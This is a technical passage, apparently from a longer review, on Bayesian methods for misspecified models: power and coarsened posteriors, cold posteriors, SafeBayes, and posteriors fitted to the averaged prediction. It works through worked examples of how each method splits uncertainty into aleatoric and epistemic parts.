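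This happens because the model's noise variance is fixed. The omitted input adds a variance of 1, so the outcomes have a variance of 2 around the best fitted regression, and only a wide posterior can add the missing variance to the forecast. The log score therefore improves if nη stays bounded (own calculation). When Ray and colleagues cross-validated the squared error instead, η approached a constant, as expected, since squared error does not depend on the forecast's width.

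In this experiment, the omitted input is independent of the recorded ones, so its variance is aleatoric given the inputs the analyst has. Tuning the learning rate by cross-validation moves that variance into the epistemic term. This is the opposite of the error made by fitting the noise variance, which counts model error as noise. An epistemic term that persists after the learning rate is tuned therefore shows only that the assumed noise was too small.

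The effect also does not appear reliably. Ray and colleagues repeated the exercise on subsamples of a 1988 survey of the wages of 28,155 American men, using regressions that left out ethnicity or the square of work experience. The same cross-validation always gave an effectively infinite η, which reduces the posterior to the maximum-likelihood estimate. This may be because the assumed noise variance was already large enough that no extra spread was needed.

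Their theorems describe the posterior at each speed of decline in η, including when the analyst chooses η from the data. If η falls more slowly than 1/n, the posterior still becomes Gaussian around the maximum-likelihood estimate, with covariance H⁻¹/(nη). The prior shifts the posterior mean away from that estimate by an amount of order 1/(nη). This shift is negligible next to sampling error only if η falls more slowly than 1/√n, which is 0.01 at 10,000 observations. If η falls exactly as fast as 1/n, the Gaussian result fails in general. For the exponential families they examine, the posterior instead converges to a distribution from the same family as the prior, so the prior's shape continues to matter however large n becomes. The learning rate of 0.00022 required for the straight line belongs to this last regime.

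### Coarsened posteriors

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, arrive at a 1/n learning rate by design. They imagine that the model generated some ideal data and that the analyst sees a slightly corrupted version. Conditioning on the observed values as if they were the ideal ones would then be a mistake. Instead, she conditions on the event that the distribution of the ideal data lies within some distance of the distribution of the observed data. If she measures the distance by KL divergence and gives the allowed distance an exponential prior with mean 1/α, the resulting posterior is approximately a power posterior with

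η = α/(α + n), so that nη = 1/(1/n + 1/α)

The effective sample size is close to n at first and can never exceed α.

Their first example tests whether a coin is fair when the recording process may shift the proportion of heads by about 0.02, a tolerance that corresponds to α = 1,250. Suppose the coin is initially equally likely to be fair or unfair, and 51% of 100,000 recorded tosses are heads. The standard posterior gives a fair coin a probability of about one in two million, while the coarsened posterior gives it 96%. If 56% are heads, which is more than the tolerance allows, the coarsened probability falls to 0.4% (own calculation from their approximation).

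Miller and Dunson tested clustering on data from two groups with skewed distributions, using mixtures of Gaussians with an unknown number of components. Under the standard posterior, the number of components kept growing as data accumulated, because several Gaussians can approximate one skewed group. It settled at two under the coarsened posterior.

McLatchie and colleagues acknowledge that coarsening is the clearest exception to their theorem. The coarsened posterior never concentrates, so forecasts with different values of α remain different however large the sample. If an analyst applied the same exponent to the straight-line model, with noise fixed at its fitted value and α set to 2.2, the average epistemic term would stay at about 0.0889 as the sample grew.

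But that number would come from her choice of α. With known noise, the outcomes still don't affect the width of the line's posterior, so she would report the same epistemic term if the model were correct (own calculation). According to Miller and Dunson, the main drawback of coarsening is a related one, that the posterior is too spread out when the model is less misspecified than expected. Coarsening makes sense for someone who knows independently how wrong her model is, for instance from a known recording error, but it doesn't estimate that error.

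### Widening the noise itself

Every method so far widens the distribution over parameters but leaves the forecast for each parameter value, p(y | x, θ), unchanged. In 2021, Wu and Martin proposed tempering both. As McLatchie and colleagues describe this twice-tempered prediction, the analyst also raises each forecast to the power η, rescales it to integrate to one, and averages the results over the power posterior. If the noise is Gaussian with variance s², each tempered forecast has variance s²/η.

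The widening of the noise doesn't depend on n, so it remains when the posterior concentrates. For the line with noise fixed at 0.01, a learning rate of 0.101 raises the forecast variance to 0.0989. However, the analyst would have obtained the same forecast, with the same poor coverage at x = 1, by estimating the noise variance. The added variance belongs to each individual forecast, so it counts as aleatoric, and the epistemic term still goes to zero (own calculation).

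In the coin example, a learning rate of 0.185 changes the 0.9 model's forecast to 0.6, the real chance of heads (own calculation). The entropy split then correctly assigns all the uncertainty to chance, because no model error remains. The parabola is harder because no single learning rate is right for every x.

### Cold posteriors in neural networks

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) reported in *How good is the Bayes posterior in deep neural networks really?* that Bayesian neural networks predicted better with learning rates above 1, which is surprising because all the arguments above favour rates below 1. Researchers named this the cold posterior effect, by analogy with physics, because 1/η acts as a temperature. A cold posterior counts the data more than once, so where the Gaussian approximation holds, η = 10 cuts the epistemic term in the variance formula to a tenth.

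If the model and prior were right, such overcounting should not improve predictions on average, so the finding suggested that something in the setup was wrong. Aitchison (2021), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, attributed it to the usual likelihood, which ignores the careful curation of the standard image collections. Suppose that an image enters the collection only if two annotators independently choose the same label. If the network gives that label a probability of 0.8, the chance that both choose it is 0.8², or 0.64, so the label's probability should enter the likelihood with an exponent of 2 (own calculation, leaving out the images on which annotators disagree). On this account, η above 1 corrects a misspecified likelihood, just as η below 1 does in other problems. Whether η should be above or below 1 depends on whether the model understates or overstates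 the information in each observation.

McLatchie and colleagues instead connect the effect to the flat curves in their own experiments and call it much more universal than a peculiarity of neural networks. Their theorem could explain why η = 10 does no worse than η = 1 in a large sample, but not why it would do clearly better, since the theorem predicts that the two forecasts become the same. They also acknowledge that Bayesian neural networks never meet the theorem's assumptions.

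## SafeBayes: choosing the learning rate from the data

In most of the examples so far, the posterior settled quickly on one wrong distribution. SafeBayes, which Peter Grünwald proposed in 2012, addresses nearly the opposite failure, in which the posterior can stay spread over bad distributions for a long time although the model contains a much better one. It looks for a learning rate η at which the posterior settles on the better distribution.

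### A regression with perfect points

Grünwald and van Ommen demonstrate the failure with a simple regression. Each observation depends on a fair coin flip. After heads, x is uniform between −1 and 1, and y is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance σ₀². After tails, x and y are both 0. The analyst fits polynomials of degree 0 to 50, each with a constant noise variance, and puts a prior on both the degree and the coefficients.

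The true mean of y is 0 at every x, so the best curve is a flat line at zero, which belongs to the simplest model. The models are wrong only in assuming that the noise variance is constant. The true variance is 0 at x = 0 and σ₀² everywhere else, and the KL-closest constant variance is the average, σ₀²/2.

The points at (0, 0) lie exactly on the correct line, yet including them makes standard Bayes perform worse. The posterior moves to polynomials of higher and higher degree as the sample grows, and after 100 observations its average curve clearly overfits. If the analyst removes these points and fits only the noisy half, standard Bayes does well.

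This doesn't contradict the theorems on posterior concentration, because the standard posterior eventually recovers when the number of predictors is finite. But recovery took much longer when Grünwald and van Ommen allowed 100 predictors instead of 50, and they infer that with no upper limit the posterior would never recover. They base this on simulations, although Grünwald and Langford had earlier proved a similar result for a more artificial classification problem.

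### Why the bad curves win

Barron showed in 1998 that, even when the model is wrong, the total expected log score of the averaged Bayesian forecasts exceeds that of the best single distribution by only a small amount. For the usual parametric models, this excess is about (k/2) log n nats plus a constant, where k is the number of parameters in the smallest model containing that distribution. With six parameters and 100 observations, it is about 14 nats (own calculation). Yet in Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiment, which has six such parameters, the squared error of the standard forecasts was about three times that of the best single distribution until around 100 observations.

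A good log score can accompany a bad squared error because the averaged forecast may lie outside the model. Each distribution in the model has a noise variance that is constant across x, and for any such distribution a near-optimal log score implies a near-optimal squared error. An average of many of these distributions can have a variance that changes with x.

In the polynomial example, a high-degree curve passes close to many of the noisy points, so its fitted noise variance is small. At x = 0, where half the sample lies, the curves agree and the averaged forecast is very narrow. Elsewhere they disagree, so it is wider. Grünwald and van Ommen plot the forecast's variance after 50 observations and find it far below σ₀²/2 at x = 0.

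For example, let σ₀² be 1/20, so the best single distribution has a noise variance of 0.025. Suppose the averaged forecast has a variance of 0.0025 at x = 0 and 0.025 elsewhere. It gains 1.15 nats over that distribution at every perfect point. At the noisy points, the squared distance between its mean and the truth can reach 0.058 before the loss cancels the gain. At that limit, the average squared error would be 0.054, more than twice the flat line's 0.025 (own calculation).

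Grünwald and van Ommen call it hypercompression when the averaged forecasts beat the best single distribution by a wide margin on the log score. The name comes from data compression, where the log score in bits is the length of a code for the data. If the data came from the model and prior, the averaged forecasts would beat the true parameter by K nats in total with probability at most e^(−K). In the main experiment, the lead over the best single distribution after about 90 observations corresponded to a probability below e^(−30), or less than one in ten trillion.

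The posterior also divides its uncertainty wrongly, reporting real noise as epistemic uncertainty, whereas the line fitted to the parabola reports misfit as noise. The forecast's variance at x = 0 includes the aleatoric term, which is the average fitted noise variance, so that term can be no larger than the forecast's variance there. Much of the forecast's width away from zero must therefore come from the epistemic term.

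### The algorithm

SafeBayes starts with a grid of learning rates. In the main experiment there were 25 of them, from 1 down to 1/256, each smaller than the last by a factor of 2^(1/3). For each η on the grid, the algorithm goes through the data in order. Before each observation, it computes the power posterior from all the earlier ones, then scores the new outcome and adds the score to a running total:

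S(η) = Σ average over θ of [−log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)]

The average is over the power posterior from the first i − 1 observations. The algorithm returns the η with the smallest total, or the largest such η if several tie.

The ordinary Bayesian total differs only in the order of two operations:

B(η) = Σ −log [average over θ of p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)]

B averages the forecasts before taking the logarithm. At η = 1, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model and prior gave to the whole dataset, which is the usual Bayesian criterion for comparing models. Grünwald and van Ommen found that choosing η by minimising B tends to leave η close to 1, because B rewards hypercompression, the source of the trouble.

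It cannot lower S, at least in expectation, because an average of single distributions' expected scores is never better than the best of those scores. A low S therefore requires the posterior to put most of its weight on distributions that predict well on their own.

A second version, I-SafeBayes, scores the single distribution at the mean of the parameters. The "I" stands for "in-model". The original is called R-SafeBayes, for "randomised", because S is the expected score of a forecaster who draws one θ at random for each prediction. If the noise variance is fixed, I-SafeBayes picks the η whose posterior mean has given the smallest squared errors so far.

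R-SafeBayes is less dependable when the noise variance is fixed. Its score then has one term for the squared error divided by the assumed noise variance, and another for the width of the posterior. If the analyst sets the noise variance much too high, the first term shrinks but the second does not, and the algorithm raises η only because that narrows the posterior. In one experiment, this version did worse than standard Bayes in small samples.

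Both versions are slow because 100 observations and 25 learning rates require computing 2,500 posteriors. The chosen η also depends on the order of the data, even when that order is arbitrary.

### The gap between the two totals

For a single outcome y, the difference between the two scores is

gap = average over θ of log [p̄(y) / p(y | θ)]

where p̄ is the averaged forecast. Grünwald and van Ommen call it the mixability gap. It is never negative, and it is zero only if all the distributions in the posterior gave y the same probability. For the coin models at 0.9 and 0.1 with equal weights, the ordinary score is 1 bit whichever side comes up. The average of the two models' scores is 1.737 bits, so the gap is 0.737 bits (own calculation).

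If y were drawn from the averaged forecast p̄, the expected gap would be the posterior average of KL(p̄‖p_θ). Mutual information is the posterior average of KL(p_θ‖p̄), the same divergence with its arguments reversed. For a Gaussian forecast with noise variance s² and a mean with posterior variance v, let r = v/s². The mutual information is then ½ log(1 + r), and the expected gap is r − ½ log(1 + r). Both are about r/2 when r is small, but at r = 100 the mutual information is 2.3 nats and the expected gap is 97.7 (own calculation). SafeBayes therefore penalises strong disagreement far more heavily than mutual information would.

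The algorithm uses real outcomes, so its gap also responds to misfit. For the straight line through the parabola, with the noise variance fixed at 0.01, the gap averages about 12.4/n nats, compared with 1/n if the line were the true mean. Mutual information is 1/n in both cases. But if the analyst uses the fitted noise variance of 0.0989, the gap drops to 1.26/n, because the inflated variance makes errors the size of the misfit likely under the model (own calculation).

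Adding up the gaps can reveal a problem that no single posterior shows. When the real coin is fair, the posterior over the 0.9 and 0.1 models nearly always puts almost all its weight on one of them, but each toss that starts from a tie between heads and tails adds 0.737 bits to the total. About 8 of the first 100 tosses start from a tie, and about 80 of the first 10,000 (own calculation). Using models at 0.2 and 0.8, Grünwald and van Ommen argue that the total grows like √n. They also prove, for a simplified class of models, that a Bayesian who trusts her model should expect much slower growth, roughly a power of log n.

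### When lowering the learning rate helps

In the polynomial example, giving the data less weight makes the posterior more concentrated because the prior favours low degrees and small coefficients. A lower η keeps the curves close to the flat line, which happens to be the best one, and therefore close to one another.

SafeBayes does nothing about the misfit of the line to the parabola, whether or not the analyst knows the noise variance. With a prior too wide to matter, lowering η only widens the posterior, which increases S. R-SafeBayes therefore chooses η = 1 and returns the standard posterior. I-SafeBayes with fixed noise does the same, because every η gives the same total and the tie goes to the largest (own calculation).

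The coin models give similar results. If the real chance of heads is 0.6, the expected value of S is lowest when the posterior moves to the 0.9 model as fast as possible, so η = 1 is again the best choice on the grid. If the coin is fair, both models have an expected score of 1.737 bits, so all learning rates do equally well on average. The cumulative gap then reveals the misspecification, but the algorithm cannot reduce it (own calculation).

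If SafeBayes chooses an η of 1, that is therefore no evidence that the model is right. Grünwald and van Ommen found that it usually chose 1/2 or 1/4 in regressions where both the model and the prior were correct, so a value below 1 is only weak evidence that the model is wrong.

### Simulations with linear regression

The main experiment uses 50 independent Gaussian predictors instead of powers of x. Only the first four affect the outcome, each with a coefficient of 0.1. In the correctly specified version, the noise variance is 1/40 throughout. In the misspecified version, the predictors and outcome are all zero in half the observations, and the noise variance is 1/20 in the rest, so the average is still 1/40. The analyst averages over models that use the first p predictors, for p from 0 to 50. The best value of p is 4 in both versions.

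Over 30 runs, standard Bayes predicted very well when the model was correct and badly when it was wrong. Under the wrong model, it was also overconfident, with larger squared errors than it predicted. SafeBayes did slightly worse than standard Bayes under the correct model and far better under the wrong one, where it usually chose an η near 0.4 at 100 observations. SafeBayes needed about twice as many observations to reach a given squared error under the wrong model as under the correct one, roughly as expected, because half of the observations were identical and carried little information.

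The results were similar for ridge regression, in which the analyst always uses all 50 predictors and relies on the prior to keep the coefficients small. Lowering η has the same effect on the average coefficients as strengthening that prior. Empirical Bayes, a common way to set the prior's strength, chooses the value that makes the observed data most probable. It failed as badly as standard Bayes under the misspecified model, again because its criterion is the score of the averaged forecast.

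When Grünwald and van Ommen chose η by leave-one-out cross-validation of the squared error, the predictions were about as good as those of SafeBayes. When they used the log score of the averaged forecast instead, the predictions were very poor. They also tried standard methods for choosing the number of predictors, including the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria and tenfold cross-validation. None of these matched SafeBayes with fewer than 150 observations.

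It is less clear how far the failure extends beyond this design. It was milder, but still present, when the easy points were scattered around zero with 1/25 the variance of the others, and when only a quarter of the points were easy. When the four coefficients were ten times as large, standard Bayes and SafeBayes had similar squared errors. A wider prior recommended in the regression literature protected standard Bayes in the original design, but when 75% of the points were easy, its squared errors were about 20 times as large as before.

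Grünwald and van Ommen admit that an analyst who looked at these data would probably notice the problem and choose another model. They also cite a master's thesis in which Jansen (2013) tested a hybrid of two SafeBayes versions on several real datasets. Standard Bayes did somewhat better than the hybrid on most of them. The hybrid also performed poorly in Grünwald and van Ommen's own simulation, so they do not regard Jansen's results as a real test of SafeBayes.

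### Later theory and real data

In the original simulations, standard Bayes succeeded with a lasso prior, which favours coefficients near zero more strongly than a Gaussian prior does. *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* (de Heide, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2019) describes a version in which the lasso fails too. This version keeps the points at (0, 0) but replaces the polynomials with 201 sine and cosine functions. With 50 observations, the standard lasso fitted the noise, and its forecast variance was small near the data and large elsewhere. An η of 0.25 gave a nearly flat curve and a nearly constant variance.

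They also compared methods on two real datasets, predicting daily maximum temperatures in Seattle and nitrogen dioxide levels in London from the time and date. The table gives mean squared errors on test data. The horseshoe is another prior that favours small coefficients.

| Method | Seattle (°C²) | London (ppm²) |
|---|---|---|
| Horseshoe | 6.53 | 1,169 |
| Standard Bayesian lasso | 6.16 | 1,201 |
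| SafeBayes lasso | 6.04 | 1,142 |

SafeBayes chose an η below 1 for both datasets. Its errors were 2% and 5% lower than the standard lasso's (own calculation), a much smaller gain than in the simulations.

The theory behind the method depends on a requirement called the central condition. For every θ in the model, it requires

expected value of [p(y | x, θ) / p(y | x, θ*)]^η ≤ 1

where the expectation is over the true distribution and θ* is the KL-closest parameter. Wu and Martin explain why this helps. Multiplying the true density by the bracketed ratio to the power η gives an imaginary model that contains the truth, at θ*. The ordinary posterior in that model is the power posterior in the original one, so an analyst who uses the right η is in effect doing standard Bayes with a correct model. Grünwald and Mehta proved that the power posterior concentrates around θ* for any η below the largest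 value that satisfies the condition, at a rate that depends on the prior.

Suppose a model estimates only the mean and assumes Gaussian noise of variance s², while the true distribution is Gaussian with variance σ². De Heide and colleagues show that the condition then holds exactly when η ≤ s²/σ². For the coin models at 0.9 and 0.1 with a real chance of 0.6, it holds up to η = 0.185 (own calculation). The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the standard posterior, with η = 1, also settles on the 0.9 model.

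De Heide and colleagues prove that, for generalised linear models such as logistic regression, some positive η satisfies the condition if large outcomes are exponentially rare, the parameters stay within bounds and the model contains the true mean. The last requirement excludes the straight line through the parabola. They suspect that the condition often holds without this requirement, but have not proved it.

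The best η can also exceed 1. In their example, the model allows probabilities of heads between 0.2 and 0.8, but the real coin always lands tails. Each toss favours the best available value, 0.2, more strongly than it would if 0.2 were correct, so the analyst can safely learn faster.

### What remains wrong when SafeBayes succeeds

If SafeBayes succeeds completely in the regression with perfect points, the posterior settles on the flat line at zero with a noise variance of σ₀²/2. The mean is then right everywhere, but the true noise variance is zero at x = 0 and σ₀² elsewhere. Nominal 95% intervals therefore contain all the perfect points but only 83% of the noisy ones (own calculation).

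The epistemic term goes to zero as the posterior concentrates. Without SafeBayes, the averaged forecast was correctly narrower where the outcomes were certain and wider where they were noisy. SafeBayes removes this variation in width along with the bad curves. To get both the mean and the noise right, an analyst has to let the noise variance depend on x.

Grünwald and van Ommen describe SafeBayes as a less ambitious alternative to going "back to the drawing board". It makes the best use of a model that the analyst has decided to keep, but doesn't make that model more realistic.

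### The dispute over concentration

SafeBayes aims to make the posterior concentrate around the best single distribution. Masegosa argues that this is the wrong goal, because he considers such concentration the main reason that Bayesian methods predict badly under misspecification. When a model is misspecified, some mixture of its distributions often scores better than any single one. He illustrates this with a linear regression that assumes too little noise. The standard posterior concentrates on one line and its forecast is too narrow, while a posterior that keeps a wide spread of intercepts matches the data better.

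The example of the coin with a 0.6 chance of heads supports his view. SafeBayes ends up forecasting 0.9, as standard Bayes does, although a fixed mixture of the two models would correctly forecast 0.6.

Grünwald and van Ommen had defended SafeBayes some years earlier by limiting the tasks it is meant for. They say that standard Bayes is preferable for someone who cares only about the log score. SafeBayes is for tasks at which the KL-closest distribution also performs well. In linear regression, these tasks are predicting with low squared error and reliably estimating the average size of that error. For other tasks, they recommend a new model or a likelihood built from the loss that matters.

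This defence works well for linear regression. The average of any set of straight lines is another straight line, so a mixture of lines can't have a lower squared error than the best single line. A spread-out posterior could improve the shape of the forecast but not its mean.

SafeBayes works less well for the log score. Barron's bound only guarantees that standard Bayes will do nearly as well as the best single distribution, and Masegosa objects that a mixture could do better still. In hypercompression, the standard posterior sometimes finds such a mixture but loses that advantage as it concentrates.

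The defence also doesn't apply to models whose average predictions lie outside the model. For example, neither of the two coin models can forecast 0.6. If heads count as 1 and tails as 0, the 0.9 forecast has an expected squared error of 0.33, against 0.24 for the mixture (own calculation). Neural networks of a fixed size usually have the same limitation, since the average of two networks' outputs is generally not the output of another network of that size. For them, concentrating on the best single parameter can worsen squared error as well as log score.

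## Posteriors fitted to the averaged prediction

For the coin with a 0.6 chance of heads, neither standard Bayes nor SafeBayes finds the mixture that forecasts 0.6. Several groups have tried to find such mixtures by changing the objective that the posterior minimises.

### Averaging before taking the logarithm

The standard posterior minimises the average log score of single distributions on the data, plus the penalty KL(Q‖prior)/n. The alternative averages the forecasts first and takes the logarithm afterwards:

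−(1/n) Σ log [average over Q of p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)] + KL(Q‖prior)/n

This objective scores the averaged forecast, which is the one the analyst will actually use.

By Jensen's inequality, a convex (upward-curving) function evaluated at an average is never more than the average of the function's values. Minus the logarithm is convex, so the new data term is never larger than the standard one. The difference between them is the mixability gap, averaged over the data.

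As the penalty shrinks, the standard posterior concentrates on θ* because its data term is linear in Q. The new data term is convex in Q, so its minimum can lie away from the extremes, at a Q spread over multiple values of θ.

To see when spreading helps, suppose the analyst moves a small share ε of the weight from θ* to some other θ. The expected log score of the averaged forecast then falls by about

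ε × (expected value of [p(y | x, θ) / p(y | x, θ*)] − 1)

A mixture beats the best single distribution if the expected ratio exceeds 1 for some θ. The central condition from the theory of SafeBayes, with a learning rate of 1, requires the expected ratio to be at most 1 for every θ, in which case convexity rules out any improvement. For the coin, the expected ratio of the 0.1 model to the 0.9 model is 3.67 (own calculation), so the analyst should mix them.

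### From a tighter bound to a new posterior

Masegosa came to this problem through PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the expected loss on new data by the training loss plus a penalty. These bounds hold with high probability over the choice of training data. The standard posterior minimises such a bound on the average loss of individual distributions. By Jensen's inequality, the same bound applies to the loss of the averaged prediction, but it is loose when the distributions differ.

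Masegosa's remedy is to subtract a variance term from the average score. For each outcome y, this term is the variance over Q of the density p(y | θ), divided by twice the square of the largest density that any θ gives to y. The average score minus the expected value of this term is still an upper bound on the score of the averaged forecast, and disagreement now lowers that bound. The densities must be bounded, so a Gaussian model needs a minimum noise variance. He also gives a tighter version, which multiplies the variance by a larger factor when the averaged forecast gives y a density far below the maximum.

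The coin shows how much the choice of bound matters. The table gives the result of minimising each objective in the limit of many tosses (own calculation):

| Objective | Weight on the 0.9 model | Forecast for heads | Expected log score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of single models | 100% | 0.90 | 1.42 |
| Masegosa's first bound | 100% | 0.90 | 1.42 |
| Masegosa's tighter bound | 86% | 0.79 | 1.11 |
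| Score of the averaged forecast | 62.5% | 0.60 | 0.97 |

Masegosa writes that learning with a second-order bound never ends in a single model, but in this example learning with the first bound does. At equal weights, that bound's variance term recovers only 0.14 bits of the 0.74-bit difference between the two scores.

Masegosa tested both bounds on small neural networks with 20 hidden units, using two standard sets of small images, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The networks either classified the images or predicted the lower half of an image from the upper half. For the ensemble versions, he started every network from the same weights and trained them all on the same batches, so only the variance term could make them differ. These ensembles had better test log scores than a single network, and the tighter bound gave better scores than the first. The variational versions also beat a single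 network, except at classifying CIFAR-10, where they did no better. He suspects that the prior was poor or the approximating family too simple.

In *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, McLatchie and colleagues review later methods and explain how their own differs. Morningstar and colleagues' PAC-m-Bayes (2022) also targets the log score of the averaged forecast, but approximates both the score and the posterior. Lai and Yao's predictive variational inference (2024) restricts Q to a convenient family. McLatchie and colleagues object that the best Q is generally not Gaussian even in the limit, so the error from such a restriction never goes away.

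Lai and Yao also consider penalising the distance from the standard posterior instead of the prior. This adds the average score of single distributions back into the objective, so the result is a compromise between that score and the score of the averaged prediction. Suppose the model is a Gaussian with unknown mean θ and variance 1, and the data have variance 4. If the two scores have equal weight, the best Gaussian Q has variance 0.56, so the forecast has a total variance of only 1.56 (own calculation).

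Shen and colleagues (2025) dealt with deterministic simulators, whose outputs have no noise and therefore no useful density. They replaced the log score with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures the distance between two distributions by comparing the average similarity of outcomes drawn from each, so it needs only simulated outcomes. McLatchie and colleagues call this method a heuristic that lacks a rigorous analysis of its behaviour.

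Their own method covers all proper scoring rules, which are scores that the true distribution minimises on average. With S as the score and P_Q as the averaged forecast, the predictively oriented posterior minimises

η Σ S(P_Q, yᵢ) + KL(Q‖prior)

For the log score, their general formula for the solution becomes

Q(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × exp(η Σ p(yᵢ | θ) / P_Q(yᵢ))

Bayes' rule uses log p(yᵢ | θ) instead of the ratio. That logarithm can be hugely negative, so a few very badly predicted observations can eliminate a parameter value. The ratio is never negative, so a parameter value that fails on half the data can keep its weight if it predicts the other half better than the averaged forecast does.

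### What the theorems guarantee

McLatchie and colleagues call misspecification non-trivial when some mixture scores better than the best single distribution, and trivial otherwise. In the most favourable non-trivial case, which they call convex recovery, some mixture equals the true distribution.

If the real chance of heads is 0.6, a mixture of the two coin models can match it, so convex recovery is possible. If it is 0.95, the misspecification is trivial, because mixing in the 0.1 model moves the forecast further from the truth. The new posterior then settles on the 0.9 model, as standard Bayes does. The epistemic term goes to zero, and the aleatoric term is 0.469 bits, although the true aleatoric uncertainty is 0.286 bits (own calculation).

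Their main theorem compares the new posterior with the generalised posterior for the same score, which includes standard Bayes. It assumes independent data, a convex score, enough prior weight near the relevant parameters and a learning rate η of about 1/√n. The average score on the data must also approach its expected value for all Q at once, or satisfy a related condition that is easier to check but excludes the log score. For large enough n:

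- if the model is correct, the new forecast is worse by at most an amount that shrinks roughly like log(n)/√n;
- under non-trivial misspecification, the new forecast is strictly better on average, and it approaches the best possible mixture at about that rate;
- under convex recovery, it approaches the true distribution.

The rate can be slower for the log score. McLatchie and colleagues stress that the advantage appears at finite sample sizes, although the theorem doesn't give a minimum n.

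They also prove, assuming convex recovery, that a 95% prediction set eventually contains 95% of outcomes. In the XOR problem, where convex recovery fails, the best single logistic regression gives every label a probability of 0.5, for a log score of 1 bit. But a steep logistic curve can classify any three of the four inputs correctly, and an equal mixture of the four such classifiers gives the correct label a probability close to 0.75 on every input. No mixture of logistic regressions has a better expected log score.

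The score falls to 0.415 bits, and the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also improves. Each classifier is nearly certain, so the aleatoric term is correctly close to zero. The epistemic term stays at 0.811 bits however much data the analyst collects. The forecast is still badly calibrated, because labels given a probability of 75% are correct every time (own calculation).

A posterior fitted to the averaged prediction can improve coverage in practice, even without a guarantee. McLatchie and colleagues used a Gaussian regression with 21 parameters to predict redshift, a measure related to distance, for about 78,000 galaxies and quasars. Redshifts have a long upper tail that one such regression can't represent. The standard posterior's prediction intervals were too narrow at nominal levels above 90%. The new posterior's coverage was much closer to nominal, and its log score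 was better.

### When noise is reported as epistemic

XOR is a favourable case for the new labels, but the N(θ, 1) model can produce the opposite result. Suppose an analyst uses it for data from N(0, 4), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4.

The KL-closest value is θ = 0, and the standard posterior concentrates there. Its forecast approaches N(0, 1), so the aleatoric term is 1 and the epistemic term is nearly zero. The 95% interval runs from −1.96 to 1.96 and contains about 67% of outcomes.

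The best Q under the new objective is N(0, 3). Adding noise of variance 1 to θ then gives exactly the true distribution, N(0, 4), and no other Q does this. The expected log score falls from 2.92 to 2.11 nats. Standard Bayes does not produce this Q because it averages the scores of the individual distributions in Q, and that average is 4.42 nats.

The analyst could also keep standard Bayes and estimate the noise variance. The table compares the three approaches in the limit of many observations (own calculation):

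| Method | Aleatoric term | Epistemic term | Coverage of 95% interval | Expected log score (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Bayes, noise fixed at 1 | 1 | 0 | 67% | 2.92 |
| Averaged-forecast objective, noise fixed at 1 | 1 | 3 | 95% | 2.11 |
| Standard Bayes, noise estimated | 4 | 0 | 95% | 2.11 |

The last two rows describe the same forecast, so no score can distinguish them. But three quarters of the variance is epistemic under one method and none is under the other. The true distribution of y has a variance of 4, all of it aleatoric by the definition used here. The new objective therefore corrects the total variance by counting noise as something the analyst could learn.

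The spread in θ could be real if each observation comes from a different object. The objects' true values might vary with variance 3, while the instrument adds noise of variance 1. Alternatively, the objects might be identical and the instrument's noise might have variance 4 instead of the 1 the analyst assumes. With one reading per object, both situations produce the same distribution of data. Two readings of each object would distinguish them, because the covariance between the readings would be 3 in the first situation and 0 in the second (own calculation).

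Masegosa's regression, which assumes too little noise, is an earlier published example of this mislabelling, because its spread of intercepts only reproduces the effect of the missing noise.

McLatchie and colleagues found the same effect in a classification experiment. They spread 1,000 points over a square divided into quadrants. The label was always 0 in one quadrant, always 1 in the opposite one, and a fair coin toss in the other two. Standard logistic regression fitted a single boundary and was overconfident in the coin-toss quadrants. The new posterior put its weight on two boundaries and came close to the true distribution.

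Those two boundaries agree where the label is fixed and disagree where it is random. If both are steep, the mutual information in the coin-toss quadrants is nearly 1 bit and the aleatoric term is nearly zero. Because the labels there are pure chance, the mutual information should be zero and the aleatoric term 1 bit (own calculation). An active-learning program that selects points with high mutual information would keep requesting labels in the quadrants where there is nothing to learn.

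The original mislabelling also remains. If the data come from N(0, 0.25), they are less spread out than the model assumes, and averaging over θ can only widen the forecast. The new posterior therefore concentrates at θ = 0 and gives a noise variance of 1, four times the true value (own calculation).

Some spread also remains when the model is correct. For data from N(0, 1), the standard posterior variance of θ after 10,000 observations is 0.0001. Under the new objective, it is about 0.01 with η = 1, a hundred times as large, and about 0.11 with η = 1/√n (own calculation, for a Gaussian Q, a wide prior and a sample variance of 1). McLatchie and colleagues acknowledge that the concentration rate they prove is slower than usual and attribute this to the learning rate, but in this example the new objective slows concentration even at η = 1. An analyst who sees a modest epistemic term at one sample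 size can't tell whether it will persist with more data.

### Two groups of golfers?

McLatchie and colleagues see the persistent spread as a way to find out what is wrong with a model. Their main illustration is a logistic regression that uses distance to the hole to predict success, applied to 5,988 putts by professional golfers.

The standard posterior concentrated on one curve, but the new posterior for the effect of distance had two peaks. Its forecasts were fairly precise for short putts and much more spread out for long ones, and the two peaks were clearest at middle distances. McLatchie and colleagues suggest that the data may contain two groups of golfers with different skills.

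The data alone can't show that there are two groups of golfers. Each putt either succeeds or fails, so the log score depends on Q only through the average probability of success at each distance. Two groups with different logistic curves can have the same average as one group with a single curve of another shape. The two peaks are evidence that no logistic curve fits well. To show that there are two groups, one would need to know who took each putt and check whether some golfers consistently do better than others at the same distance.

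In another example, they modelled median house prices in 506 census tracts around Boston from the prices in neighbouring tracts. The new posterior had a large peak for tracts priced like their neighbours and a smaller one for expensive tracts surrounded by cheaper ones. But the dataset records every value above $50,000 as $50,000, which creates a second peak in the prices. Part of the posterior's smaller peak may therefore come from this cap rather than from a second kind of neighbourhood.

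### Straight lines have a straight average

A mixture can represent a distribution that no single parameter value can, but it can't always represent the right mean. Since a mixture of straight lines has a straight-line mean, its expected squared error in the parabola example can't fall below 0.0989, the value for the best single line.

The log score can still improve a lot. Suppose the analyst knows that the noise variance is 0.01 and lets Q consist of tangents to the parabola. The tangent at x = t has height 2tx − t², which is (x − t)² below the curve. If t is spread evenly between −1 and 1, many tangents pass close to the curve at any given x, so the averaged forecast has a sharp peak near x² and a long tail below it. Its model error is about 1.0 nat per observation, against 4.44 for the best single line with the same noise (own calculation).

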